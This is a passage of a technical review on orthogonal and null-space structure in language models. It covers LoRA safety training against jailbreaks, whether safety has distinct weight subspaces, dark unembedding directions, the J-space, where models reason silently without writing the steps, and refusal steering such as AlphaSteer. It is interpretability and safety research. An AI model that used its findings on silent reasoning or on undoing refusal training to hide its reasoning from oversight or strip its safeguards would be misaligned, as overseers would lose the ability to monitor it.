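| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 7.80 | 69.47 | 70.2 |
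| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 18.30 | 54.48 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights | 0.05 | 9.34 | 32.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 0.45 | 53.49 | 45.6 |
| Mistral 7B, before | 56.70 | 56.81 | 10.0 |
| Mistral 7B, all weights | 0.00 | 6.25 | 0.4 |
| Mistral 7B, LoRA | 7.15 | 53.36 | 12.6 |

LoRA removed most of the unsafe responses with little loss of other abilities, although Mistral's MMLU score still fell by more than 3 points. For Qwen, adding 12,000 general examples to the full training worked less well than LoRA. The model still gave unsafe responses to 16.25% of the prompts and scored 61.4% on MATH-500.

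The very low MMLU scores of 9% and 6% probably reflect models often failing to choose an option, rather than forgetting what they knew. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%. Mou and colleagues also found that the fully trained models frequently refused harmless requests.

LoRA also remained effective when the researchers added jailbreaks in three rounds. By the end, Llama's rate of unsafe responses fell from 18.30% to 1.50%, and its MMLU score dropped by less than a point. However, the attacks came from a fixed set and were not adapted to the trained model.

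### How orthogonal the safety update is

Mou and colleagues attributed these results to orthogonality, although the training did not require it. They compared the eight main input directions of each update with the eight that the original weights amplify most. The largest cosines between the two sets were typically below 0.1 for LoRA but above 0.4 for full training.

A value below 0.1 is close to what chance would produce. In 4,096 dimensions, the largest of the 64 cosines between two random sets of eight directions is typically about 0.04, and the largest across roughly 200 weight matrices is about 0.06. The notable result is therefore how strongly the changes from full training aligned with the original weights' main directions.

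The comparison also does not test whether $DX=0$. Suppose the original weights multiply the first input dimension by 10 and the second by 1. Their main direction is (1, 0). A change that responds only to (0, 1) is orthogonal to that direction, but it still alters the output for every input with a nonzero second component. Testing for interference would require comparing the update with the model's actual inputs.

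Another of their measurements comes closer to that test. In most layers, LoRA changed the weights more than full training did, yet it changed the model's internal activity less for harmless instructions and more for jailbreaks, as a partly null change should. LoRA updates for finance and programming overlapped more with the original directions and reduced general performance more. This also fits the explanation, but the comparison covers only three subjects.

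### Whether safety has weight directions of its own

If safety occupied its own directions, engineers could protect it by keeping later training out of those directions. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models. Their candidate safety subspace consisted of the main directions of either the weight change that turned each base model into an aligned one or the change produced by training on safe responses alone. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems or harmful responses and kept only the part of each update that lay in the candidate subspace.

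These directions affected behaviour more than random ones, but they weren't specific to safety. Mathematics training improved mathematics more when restricted to these directions than to random ones, and harmful training made the models more harmful. The differences could be small. With three quarters of the directions kept, Llama 3.2 1B's harmfulness score on a scale from 1 to 5 was 3.66 for the main directions and 3.56 for random ones.

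The researchers also took an update learned from training data that was 20% harmful and tried to make it less harmful by removing the part that lay in the candidate subspace. Harmfulness fell, but so did performance in mathematics. The method hurt mathematics performance more than removing random directions did, and it reduced harmfulness no faster.

Safety-related updates also did not share directions that other updates lacked. In the aligned models, the update from harmful training overlapped more with the mathematics update than with the original alignment change. In the safety-trained models, the mathematics and safety updates overlapped the most.

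Ponkshe and colleagues concluded that safety is not linearly separable in either weights or activations, but their evidence does not fully support the claim about activations. They found that harmful and harmless prompts produced activity in overlapping subspaces, but two groups can vary along the same main directions and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose harmless prompts produce activity at (5, 1) and (−5, 1), and harmful ones at (5, −1) and (−5, −1). The main direction of both groups is (1, 0), but the sign of the second number separates them perfectly. Steering activations at run time might therefore still work, even if no subspace of the weights is reserved for safety.

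The two sets of results about weights are compatible because a separate solution can exist even if ordinary training does not find it. Mou and colleagues found that a particular kind of training can add refusals with little damage to other abilities. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the weight changes from ordinary alignment or safety training do not identify directions that only safety uses. In the two-dimensional example above, the changes (2, 0) and (2, −2) both give the right output for the new input, but only the second preserves the stored output. Mou and colleagues also measured strong overlap after full training, which also suggests that ordinary training does not find a separate solution.

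The studies also examined different sides of the weight matrix. Mou and colleagues compared the input directions that an update responds to. Ponkshe and colleagues projected updates as $PD$ instead of $DP$, which restricts the directions in which a layer's output can change. For an input $x$, the change is then $P(Dx)$, which can be nonzero for any stored input. Their result therefore counts against filtering updates by output direction, but does not rule out protecting particular inputs.

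Neither result means that an orthogonal safety update would survive later training. In the same example, adding (−2, 0) to the protected weights would move the new output from 5 back to 3, undoing what the network had learned. Mou and colleagues tested their models against jailbreaks, but not against further training on harmful data. Fine-tuning both the LoRA and fully trained models on the same contaminated mathematics data would show whether refusals learned through LoRA last longer.

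## Activity in language models that does not reach the next word

A weight change can preserve a model's existing outputs if it has no effect on the inputs that produce them. Similarly, activity in a running model can leave the next word unchanged if it lies along directions that don't affect the unembedding's scores for possible next tokens. These directions are the closest counterpart to the output-null directions of motor cortex.

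Motor cortex has null directions because its neurons outnumber its outputs, but a language model has far more outputs than dimensions. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions in its residual stream and 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, so every direction could affect some token's score. If a direction has no effect on the scores through the unembedding, training must have caused this.

### Directions that the unembedding barely reads

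Singular value decomposition finds these directions by splitting the unembedding matrix into three parts:

$$W_U=U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the residual stream, and the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of scores. The diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, $\sigma_i$. Because $\lVert W_Uv_i\rVert=\sigma_i$, moving the residual stream one unit along $v_i$ changes the scores by a vector of length $\sigma_i$. Moving one unit along a direction with a singular value of 10 therefore changes the scores 100 times as much as moving one unit along a direction with a singular value of 0.1.

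Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, applied this decomposition to Meta's Llama 2 models and called the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values "dark". Cancedda had suspected that models might use them to carry information over long stretches of text without affecting the next-word prediction, but the experiments pointed to a different use.

Attention lets each token's position draw information from earlier positions. Its many units, called heads, must each distribute a fixed total of attention, even when there is no useful information to draw. Heads often put the excess on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. In the 13-billion-parameter model, an early layer writes a very large and almost entirely dark vector at the first token. This vector attracts the excess attention and remains until the last few layers erase it.

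Removing the dark components made the model's predictions much worse. Cancedda then swapped these components between texts, matching tokens by position. Because the first token is the same in every text, the swap left the sink intact, and disturbing the dark directions was no longer especially harmful to the predictions. Cancedda concluded that the main function of these directions was to support the sink.

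*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports another use for dimensions that the unembedding barely reads. GPT-2 Small has roughly a dozen of them, because the singular values of its unembedding matrix drop almost to zero after about the 755th. A few neurons in the last layer write almost exclusively to these dimensions. These neurons have large output weights even though training penalises large weights, so they presumably do something useful. Earlier researchers had named them entropy neurons because they seemed to regulate how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. The paper also reports them in larger models, including the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

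### How a null component changes confidence

Entropy neurons act through normalisation. Before applying the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream vector by its length, up to a constant factor. Suppose the part of the vector visible to the unembedding has length 3. With no null component, division gives the visible part a length of 1. If a neuron adds a null component of length 4 at right angles to the visible part, the whole vector has length $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$, and division gives the visible part a length of only 3/5, or 0.6.

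Every score, and every gap between scores, therefore shrinks by 40%. If one token led its only rival by 2, its lead falls to 1.2 and its probability falls from 88% to 77%. The ranking stays the same, but the model is less confident. In this respect, the null component acts like the gain signal proposed for smooth pursuit, which changes the strength of a response without supplying its content.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing a neuron's activity with its average value and measuring the effect on the model's predictions, once with the normalisation's divisor free to change and once with it fixed. Fixing the divisor removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

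The researchers also gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens followed by exact repeats. The model became more confident during the repeats because it could copy the earlier text. When they stopped one entropy neuron from rising above its average activity in the original passage, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. The neuron had been lowering the model's confidence, which slightly increases the loss on correct predictions but prevents very large losses when a confident prediction is wrong.

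A component of the residual stream can therefore be null for the unembedding matrix and still change the probabilities. Conversely, a component that adds the same amount to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, even though the corresponding singular value may be large.

### Dark components and the use of context

Activity in a model's middle layers can affect later attention heads and other components before it reaches the unembedding. These components can respond to any direction, including the "dark" ones that the unembedding largely ignores, and produce activity that affects the next-word scores. Similarly, signals in motor cortex that are null for the tongue can reach the medulla.

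In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) tested whether dark components away from the first token matter in this way. They studied Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose residual streams have 4,096 dimensions, and defined the last 205 singular directions as dark. They never altered the first token, so the attention sink could not explain their results.

In a copying test, the models received 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 tokens. The researchers swapped dark components between sequences at matching positions, in four consecutive layers at a time, and rescaled each vector to its original length. In Qwen, swaps starting anywhere from layer 4 to layer 20 reduced accuracy on the repeated half almost to zero, while accuracy fell less in Llama.

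Any large disturbance might interfere with copying, so the researchers also swapped directions from the middle of the singular-value range as a control. They adjusted how many directions they swapped until predictions on ordinary text worsened as much as they had in the original test. These control swaps left most of Qwen's copying intact.

A further experiment tested the use of a passage separately from the recall of stored facts. To test passage use, the researchers used NQ-Swap and ConflictQA, which pair questions with passages that support a false answer. For example, one NQ-Swap passage names Gyanendra of Nepal as the actor who played Crocodile Dundee. The researchers counted how often the model gave the passage's answer a higher probability than the answer from its stored knowledge. They tested recall with yes-or-no questions without a passage. This time, they shuffled the dark components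 among the positions within each text. The table shows the results for layers 20 to 23.

| Share preferring the passage's answer or the correct fact | Qwen, undisturbed | Qwen, control | Qwen, dark | Llama, undisturbed | Llama, control | Llama, dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap (passage) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| ConflictQA (passage) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
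| Cities (stored facts) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sports (stored facts) | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Celebrities (stored facts) | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

In Qwen, the control involved 2,648 dimensions, about thirteen times as many as the dark space, yet it reduced the model's use of passages far less. The NQ-Swap figure fell steadily as more dark dimensions were shuffled, to 0.76 with 32 dimensions, 0.63 with 64, 0.37 with 128 and 0.22 with 205.

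As the passage's answer became less likely, an unrelated but plausible answer gained almost as much probability as the remembered one. The dark components therefore seem to help the model use its context rather than select between the passage's answer and the remembered one.

The factual questions were shorter and had no passage, so shuffling across positions had less to disrupt. Asking about stored facts after an irrelevant passage would make the comparison fairer. This objection applies less to the swaps in the copying test because they kept every component at its original position.

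The result does not necessarily contradict Cancedda's exchange experiment, which measured average performance on ordinary text. Such an average can hide a severe failure on tasks that depend on retrieving a particular earlier token. Kuleshova and colleagues likewise found that ordinary prediction mostly survived when they disturbed the dark space in layers other than the first and last. The two studies also used different models, and the smaller effects in Llama show that the importance of dark components varies between models.

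Increasing the dark components relative to the rest made both models follow the passage more often, though in Llama the benefit was greatest at a small increase and shrank beyond that. The researchers suspect that dark directions influence which positions attention heads attend to, but they have not traced the circuit. The directions are not completely null, since dark components supplied 11% of the length of the score vector in Qwen's last layer and 25% in Llama's.

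### The Jacobian lens

Applying the unembedding to a middle layer shows which words would score highly if the model stopped there, but it ignores everything later layers do. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) introduced a method that includes the average effect of those layers.

Their Jacobian lens starts from a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian. Each entry gives the change in one dimension of the final residual stream for a small change in one dimension at an earlier layer. For layer $\ell$, the researchers average this matrix:

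$$J_\ell=\Big\langle\frac{\partial z_s}{\partial x_t^{(\ell)}}\Big\rangle_{s\ge t}$$

Here $x_t^{(\ell)}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, and $z_s$ is the final residual stream at the same or a later position $s$. The angle brackets stand for the average over token positions in 1,000 text samples. Each row of $W_UJ_\ell$ is a lens vector for one token. Activity along that vector tends to make the model produce the token now or later in the text.

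In a two-dimensional example, suppose the unembedding reads only the first dimension for some token, so $W_U=(1\;\;0)$. If later layers add half of the second dimension to the first, then

$$W_UJ_\ell=(1\;\;0)\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=(1\;\;0.5)$$

Activity along the second dimension is null for the unembedding, but the lens detects it because later layers will make half of it visible.

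Averaging over contexts separates a general tendency to produce a word from the effect of one particular text, but it discards information about how the effect varies. If activity along a direction raises a word's score by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the rest, the average effect is zero. The lens also has vectors only for single tokens, so an idea whose word spans several tokens, such as photosynthesis, may appear only as a fragment of that word.

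### Why the J-space is not a subspace

The model has more tokens than residual dimensions, so the lens vectors can together span the entire residual stream, and a subspace built from all of them would exclude nothing. But the researchers found that only about 25 lens vectors are typically active above chance. They therefore define the J-space as the set of all weighted sums of a small number of lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with non-negative weights.

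The J-space is not a subspace but a union of cones, one for each choice of lens vectors. A subspace contains the sum of any two of its points, but if two points in the J-space each need 25 lens vectors and share none, their sum may need 50 and fall outside the J-space. A subspace also contains the negative of each of its points, but the negative of a point in the J-space would usually require negative weights, which the J-space does not allow.

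The researchers divide activity into parts inside and outside the J-space by finding the nearest point in any of the cones and subtracting it. The remainder may not be perpendicular to every lens vector. Suppose the lens vectors point along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and only one may be active. The nearest point to (2, 1) is then (1.5, 1.5), and the remainder, (0.5, −0.5), still has a component of 0.5 along (1, 0).

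The J-space part accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activity. It can still be important, like the force readout in motor cortex, which also captured little of the population's variance.

### Reasoning without writing the steps

Changing the activity in the J-space tests whether the model uses it. One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens vector for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activity along the vectors for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

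They repeated this with 50 questions that each required an unstated intermediate step. After the exchange, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the answer implied by the new intermediate step in 54% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each did so in 70%.

Exchanging the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the model than exchanging the numbers directly, which suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number. If the vector for "ant" had worked because it already contained some of the direction for "6", both exchanges should have taken effect at the same depth.

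A stronger test used directions that the researchers had found without the lens. They averaged activity over prompts implying the same intermediate, then split each average into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 cases, compared with 28% for the remainder. When the researchers also held the relevant J-space activity at its original values, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect had depended on later layers writing the intermediate into the J-space.

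The model can also use the same intermediate representation for different operations. Replacing the vector for France with the one for China changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent. But in 192 tests with countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 swaps put the expected answer first. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the count to 101. Swaps worked best for countries. They worked poorly for number words, perhaps because the model stores small numbers in directions that their lens vectors don't capture.

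### Deliberate control

Instructions can put content into the J-space while the model writes about something else. In one test, the model had to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while silently calculating $3^2-2$. The lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, but the model wrote only the sentence.

This control is imperfect. Mentioning a concept in the prompt was enough to put it in the J-space on most trials, and telling the model to focus on it added only a little. Telling the model that the concept was irrelevant reduced its presence, but forbidding the model to think about it had little effect.

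Control was also unreliable when the model had to count the characters in a line silently. In Opus 4.5, between 14% and 56% of the numbers at the top of the lens readout matched the true count, depending on how the researchers phrased the instruction. When a concept appears during copying, it is therefore better evidence that the model can hold the concept silently than that an instruction can set the J-space precisely.

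### Tasks that bypass the J-space

The J-space does not carry everything the model uses. The researchers showed the model eight passages and swapped the lens vector for each passage's language with another language's. When they swapped Spanish for French, the model called a Spanish passage French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

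The vector for "Spanish" was equally active in all of these tasks, so its presence did not mean that every task used it. But the exchange covered only the question's tokens, so the model could still have taken the language from the J-space at the passage's tokens when it continued the text.

A test of line length avoids this problem. To continue a passage with lines of fixed width, the model has to track how many characters it has written. It broke the lines at roughly the right place while the lens showed no number words anywhere. When the model was asked for the count, number words appeared in its J-space, and swapping them changed the answer from 46 to 65. The count was available throughout but entered the J-space only when the model had to report it.

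The researchers also removed activity along the ten strongest lens vectors at every position, across many layers. They kept the vectors for tokens that the model was already likely to produce, to avoid deleting its answer directly. Under the heaviest removal, accuracy fell almost to zero on questions with an unstated intermediate result. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage barely changed. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, because it could read intermediate results from its own text.

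Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the work, adds that removing the J-space made the model worse at summarising and writing rhyming poetry than a much smaller, intact model. Removing it therefore damages some kinds of fluent writing as well as explicit reasoning. The researchers describe the spared tasks as automatic but cannot yet predict which tasks will need the J-space.

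### From silent concepts to the next word

The J-space carries lasting, abstract content only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. Before that range, the lens mostly produces noise. After it, the top lens word increasingly matches the token the model is about to write, and concepts stop persisting from one token to the next. Gurnee and colleagues call these last layers a motor regime because their representations drive the next output.

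During the copying task, for instance, the lens showed "orange" when the model had to think about citrus fruit, but in the last layers it showed the next piece of "crookedly". The boundary is approximate. The researchers located it after examining the data and have no independent definition of a motor representation. Predictions of the next token sometimes appear in the middle layers.

The dark space and the J-space both hold activity that need not affect the next token, but neither works quite like motor preparation.

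| Activity | Content held back | Reader that does not respond yet | What ends the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor preparation | A planned movement | The muscles | A go signal |
| Dark components in middle layers | Something that helps the model use its context | The unembedding, if applied directly at that layer | Processing by later layers, with no known trigger |
| Concepts in the J-space | An intermediate result, topic or planned word | The choice of the current token | A later layer or a later token that requires the concept |

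In motor cortex, the same neurons can hold a plan for a variable time until a signal arrives. A transformer has no such variable delay while processing a single token. Every token passes through the same layers in the same order, so a concept such as "spider" affects the answer when the computation reaches the layers that use it. The word "spider" may never appear in the output, whereas a motor plan normally becomes the movement it represents.

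Attention can carry content across tokens, which allows a longer delay before that content affects the output. When the researchers added the vector for "lightning" while the model was reading a question about injected thoughts, the model did not write the word until it reached the part of its answer that named the thought. Disabling the 1% of heads that best relayed J-space content between positions reduced the rate of such reports from 0.54 to 0.09, but disabling random heads did not reduce it. The question acts somewhat like a go cue, but it also specifies what the model should do with the stored content.

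A planned rhyme is closer to a motor plan, because the model eventually writes the word it planned. After a line ending in "night", the model planned "fight" and wrote "coming fight". When the researchers swapped the lens vectors for "fight" and "light" at every token position, the model wrote "morning light". The swap also changed the adjective before the rhyme, so the plan was not null for the words in between. This influence is useful in a poem, whereas a planned reach that moved the arm early would be a failure.

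The J-space also lacks the orthogonality that helps keep motor plans from reaching the muscles. By about 58% of the way through the model, a token's lens vector had an average cosine of around 0.7 (an angle of about 46 degrees) with the direction that the unembedding reads for that token. If the unembedding read a silent concept directly at that depth, the concept would therefore raise its own word's score. The last layers might cancel that contribution, rotate it into a null direction, or add stronger support for another word. Tracking the score for "orange" through those layers while the model copies the sentence would help distinguish these possibilities.

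## Separating concepts in a model so that each can be steered alone

A silent concept in the J-space can raise the score of its own word because the concept's direction overlaps with the word's. Overlap between different concepts causes a similar problem for steering, since strengthening one may also change another. The more ordinary training separates concepts, the less engineers need to do about this.

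### Hidden causes in separate subspaces

Language models learn by predicting the next token, which does not explicitly require orthogonal representations. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether they appear anyway. They generated sequences from five hidden processes running in parallel. At each step, every process produced a symbol, and a single token encoded the combination of all five symbols. This gave a vocabulary of 432 tokens, and nothing in the networks' input showed that each token had five parts.

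To predict well, a network has to track what the tokens so far imply about the state of each process. Each state has three components, but they are normalised, much as probabilities must add up to one, so only two can vary freely. A network could keep a separate record for each of the five processes, which takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, or one joint record of every combination of states, which takes $3^5-1=242$.

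Small transformers learned the separate records. After training, about 11 dimensions held 95% of the variance in their activity, whereas a joint record would have needed 135 for the same share. The main networks had only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint record, but networks with 480 gave similar results. The subspaces were nearly orthogonal. When the researchers varied one process at a time, the five subspaces needed 14 dimensions counted separately and 12 counted together.

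Separate records lose no information if the processes are conditionally independent, meaning that, given the current token, what an observer learns about one process does not depend on the state of another. Such processes can still influence each other's symbols, and the networks also learned separate records for a chain of processes that did.

Noise can break conditional independence. Suppose a token gives the results of two hidden coin tosses, but 20% of the time one of the four possible tokens, chosen at random, replaces it. After the token for two heads, two heads has a probability of 0.85 and each of the other three results has a probability of 0.05. Separate records of the two coins keep only each coin's 0.9 chance of being heads. Multiplying the chances from these records gives two tails a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.05. The records omit that if the token is wrong about one coin,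 it has a 50% chance of being wrong about the other.

When Shai and colleagues added noise of this kind, the networks still compressed their activity to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. The activity stayed there if there was little noise, but slowly expanded into more dimensions if there was more. The researchers interpret this as a built-in bias toward separate records, even when these make predictions somewhat less accurate. Alternatively, separate records may bring the largest early gains in accuracy, so training produces them first.

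These results can be reconciled with the earlier comparison between mice and transformers, in which the transformers predicted well without making hidden states orthogonal. Those states were alternative values of one variable, whereas Shai and colleagues found orthogonality between the representations of different processes. The possible states of a single process were not orthogonal, because similar activity represents similar predictions.

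### Known tasks and new ones

Training can also separate two ways of solving the same kind of problem. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on sequences such as the rolls of a biased die. A network can recognise a die from its training data, or estimate the odds of an unfamiliar die from the rolls so far.

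Three common dice produced 90% of the training sequences, and a varying number of rare dice produced the rest. For each common die, the researchers calculated a task vector, which is the average activity for that die minus the average for all dice. With few rare dice, activity for an unfamiliar die stayed largely within the subspace of these task vectors, as if the networks were treating the die as a mixture of known ones. With many rare dice, the networks relied more on the rolls themselves, and the activity lay almost entirely outside that subspace.

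The overlap fell only to the level expected by chance, so the angle alone is weak evidence of a special arrangement. The researchers therefore subtracted the activity in each subspace and measured how much worse the predictions became. In the table, 100% means the network lost all the improvement it gained from the earlier part of the sequence.

| Type of sequence | Task-vector subspace: common tasks | Task-vector subspace: new tasks | Orthogonal subspace: common tasks | Orthogonal subspace: new tasks |
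|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased dice | 211.1% | 12.1% | 4.0% | 95.8% |
| Markov chains | 132.0% | 13.1% | 2.1% | 99.6% |
| Linear regression | 83.6% | −1.0% | 3.0% | 85.4% |

Subtracting the same number of random directions had an effect of 3% or less. The researchers had searched for the directions that would do the most damage on rare training tasks, which makes the damage to new tasks less surprising. They had also required those directions to be orthogonal to the task vectors, but had not selected them to spare the common tasks, so the small losses on common tasks are good evidence of separation. Yan and colleagues saw a similar geometry in most of the 12 pretrained language models they examined, though they did not intervene on those models.

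### Finding subspaces without labels

In both of these studies, the researchers knew the hidden variables because they had created them. Nobody has a list of the hidden variables in an ordinary language model. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) developed a way to look for subspaces without one.

Their method assumes that features which exclude each other tend to share a subspace. If the subject of a sentence is Alice, it cannot also be Bob, so the directions for the two names can overlap with little interference. Features that often occur together need directions that overlap less.

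Neighbor distance minimization divides a model's representation space into parts. It rotates the space to bring nearest neighbours within each part as close together as possible, then merges any parts that still share a lot of information. Suppose a model stores one of three names in one subspace and one of three topics in another. A correct division leaves only three distinct points in each part, so most examples have a very close neighbour. A division that mixes names with topics can produce nine points in one part, so neighbours are further away.

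Huang and Hahn tested the method on GPT-2 Small, where earlier research had traced how the model uses certain information, such as the previous token. They replaced the activity in one subspace at a time with activity from a prompt in which that information was different. If a single subspace holds the information, replacing its activity should produce most of the effect. They measured how concentrated the effect was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when the effect is spread evenly across subspaces and close to 1 when it is concentrated in one. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.21 for a random rotation and 0.56 for the best alternative method.

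They also gave Qwen2.5-1.5B prompts such as one stating that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. A 256-dimensional subspace affected whether the model answered from stored knowledge, and a 64-dimensional one affected whether it used the prompt. But the method can only return orthogonal subspaces, so finding them does not show that the model's own variables are orthogonal. Some of the smaller subspaces had no clear meaning.

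### How far a push spreads

Steering one concept can disturb another in the same way that a new stimulus disturbs a memory. If a concept is measured by projecting activity onto its direction, a push of size $s$ along another concept's direction changes the reading by $s\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. For example, suppose the first concept has direction $u=(1,0)$ and the second has direction $v=(0.6,0.8)$, about 53 degrees away. A push of 5 along $v$ adds (3, 4) to the activity, so the reading of the first concept rises by 3, although the engineer meant to change only the second. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls such directions entangled and gives an example from word vectors. Subtracting "man" from "doctor" and adding "woman" gives a point near "nurse", so changing the gender also changes the profession.

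As with separable signals in cortex, a reader can cancel the unwanted push by using weights other than $u$. With the weights (1, −0.75), the push of (3, 4) contributes 3 − 3 = 0. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) make the general point that interference depends on the angle between the direction that represents one feature and the weights that read another. The two features' directions can be strongly correlated without causing any interference.

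This can mislead anyone who checks a steering method with a probe. A trained probe with the weights (1, −0.75) could show no interference, even though a later layer that reads the concept with the weights (1, 0) still receives the full change of 3.

Garg and colleagues also calculated how many dimensions a model needs if a weighted sum must be able to read out every feature. If $k$ features are active and their errors all add up in the same direction, each can contribute at most $\varepsilon/k$ to keep the total below $\varepsilon$. Cosines between random directions in $d$ dimensions are typically about $1/\sqrt d$, so $d$ has to be roughly $k^2/\varepsilon^2$, multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with the number of stored features. Doubling the number of active features therefore requires about four times as many dimensions. They proved that no arrangement of features can do much better,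 though nonlinear readout requires far fewer dimensions.

The way angles are measured can also affect whether concepts appear orthogonal. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) measured angles in Qwen-3-4B after a rescaling meant to make causally separate concepts orthogonal. Most pairs of language concepts with no language in common were nearly orthogonal, but the paper cautions that the rescaling itself can produce this result in a high-dimensional space. The exceptions, which matched known relationships between languages, are therefore more informative.

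### Penalising overlap between features

Engineers can try to reduce interference by training features to be more orthogonal. In *Superposition Without Interference*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) did this in Gemma 2 2B using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Their dictionary had 65,536 features, of which 20 could be active at once. They penalized the squared cosines between features, fixed the resulting directions, and then fine-tuned the language model with the autoencoder inserted halfway through it.

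They also derived an upper bound on interference. Suppose an engineer raises feature $j$ by $\delta$. Let $Y_j$ be the next-token probabilities that would follow if no other feature's reading changed, and $\hat Y_j$ the probabilities that the model actually produces. Averaged over features and inputs,

$$\text{mean of }\lVert Y_j-\hat Y_j\rVert^2\le\tfrac12\lVert A\rVert^2\left(\text{mean of }\lVert(G-I)z\rVert^2+\delta^2(m-1)\mu\right)$$

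Here $z$ is the list of feature values, $m$ is the number of features, and $\mu$ is the mean squared cosine between different features. $G$ is the matrix of cosines between all features, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The matrix $A$ turns feature values into token scores, and $\lVert A\rVert$ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

The term with $G$ describes interference that exists before the push. The term with $\delta$ adds up the side effects of the push, which changes the reading of every other feature by $\delta$ times a cosine. If all the features were orthogonal, both terms would be zero.

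The bound is weak for a dictionary this large. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so by the Welch bound $(m-1)\mu$ is at least 27. The squared distance between two lists of probabilities is never above 2, so the bound on that distance rules nothing out once $\delta\lVert A\rVert$ exceeds about 0.4. It gives a reason to expect less overlap to help, but only experiments can show whether it does.

For their main test, the researchers found 12 features that stood for men's first names and chose 30 school mathematics problems about male characters. They put each name into each problem, then swapped its feature for one of the other 11 while the model wrote its solution, for a total of 3,960 cases. The new name appeared in 62.2% of the solutions without the penalty and 74.9% with the strongest penalty. The model's accuracy on the problems did not change significantly.

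In another case, they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one related to aquariums. The model wrote about Aquaman instead and still reached the correct answer, 624.

Two measures of unwanted change gave less consistent results. With the strongest penalty, solutions kept slightly more of their original wording (77.3% of tokens in the same order, compared with 76.3% without a penalty), and the mix of active features changed slightly less. With the two weaker penalties, both measures were worse than with no penalty. The math problems were also an easy test of isolation, because their answers do not depend on the character's name. A harder test would swap a feature that represents a number or a unit and check that only the steps that use it change.

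### Steering some inputs and leaving others alone

Another approach leaves the concepts as they are and restricts when the push occurs. Adding a constant refusal direction $r$ to a model's activity can make it refuse harmful requests, but it can also make the model refuse harmless ones. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replaced the constant push with one that depends on the current activity, $h$:

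$$h'=h+\lambda\Delta h$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength. The researchers choose the matrix $\Delta$ so that $\Delta h$ is close to zero for a sample of harmless prompts and close to $r$ for harmful ones. They do this with the same kind of projection that AlphaEdit uses to protect stored facts, but apply it to activity at run time instead of to a change in the weights.

Suppose the sampled harmless prompts produce activity only along (1, 0), and a typical harmful prompt produces (3, 2). The projection removes the first number, so a harmless prompt at (5, 0) is not steered. The matrix then turns the remaining (0, 2) into $r$. A new harmless prompt at (4, 1) would be steered by half of $r$, and a harmful prompt at (3, 0) would not be steered at all. As with weight edits, the protection depends on how well the sample represents harmless prompts.

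Sheng and colleagues report that AlphaSteer blocked a wide range of jailbreaks better than earlier steering methods while largely preserving general abilities. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), which proposes a rival method that adjusts steering strength at each token, found a worse trade-off for AlphaSteer in all three models it compared, especially Qwen 2.5 7B. AlphaSteer's null space separates groups of prompts rather than concepts, so when the push does occur, $r$ can interfere with other concepts as much as before.

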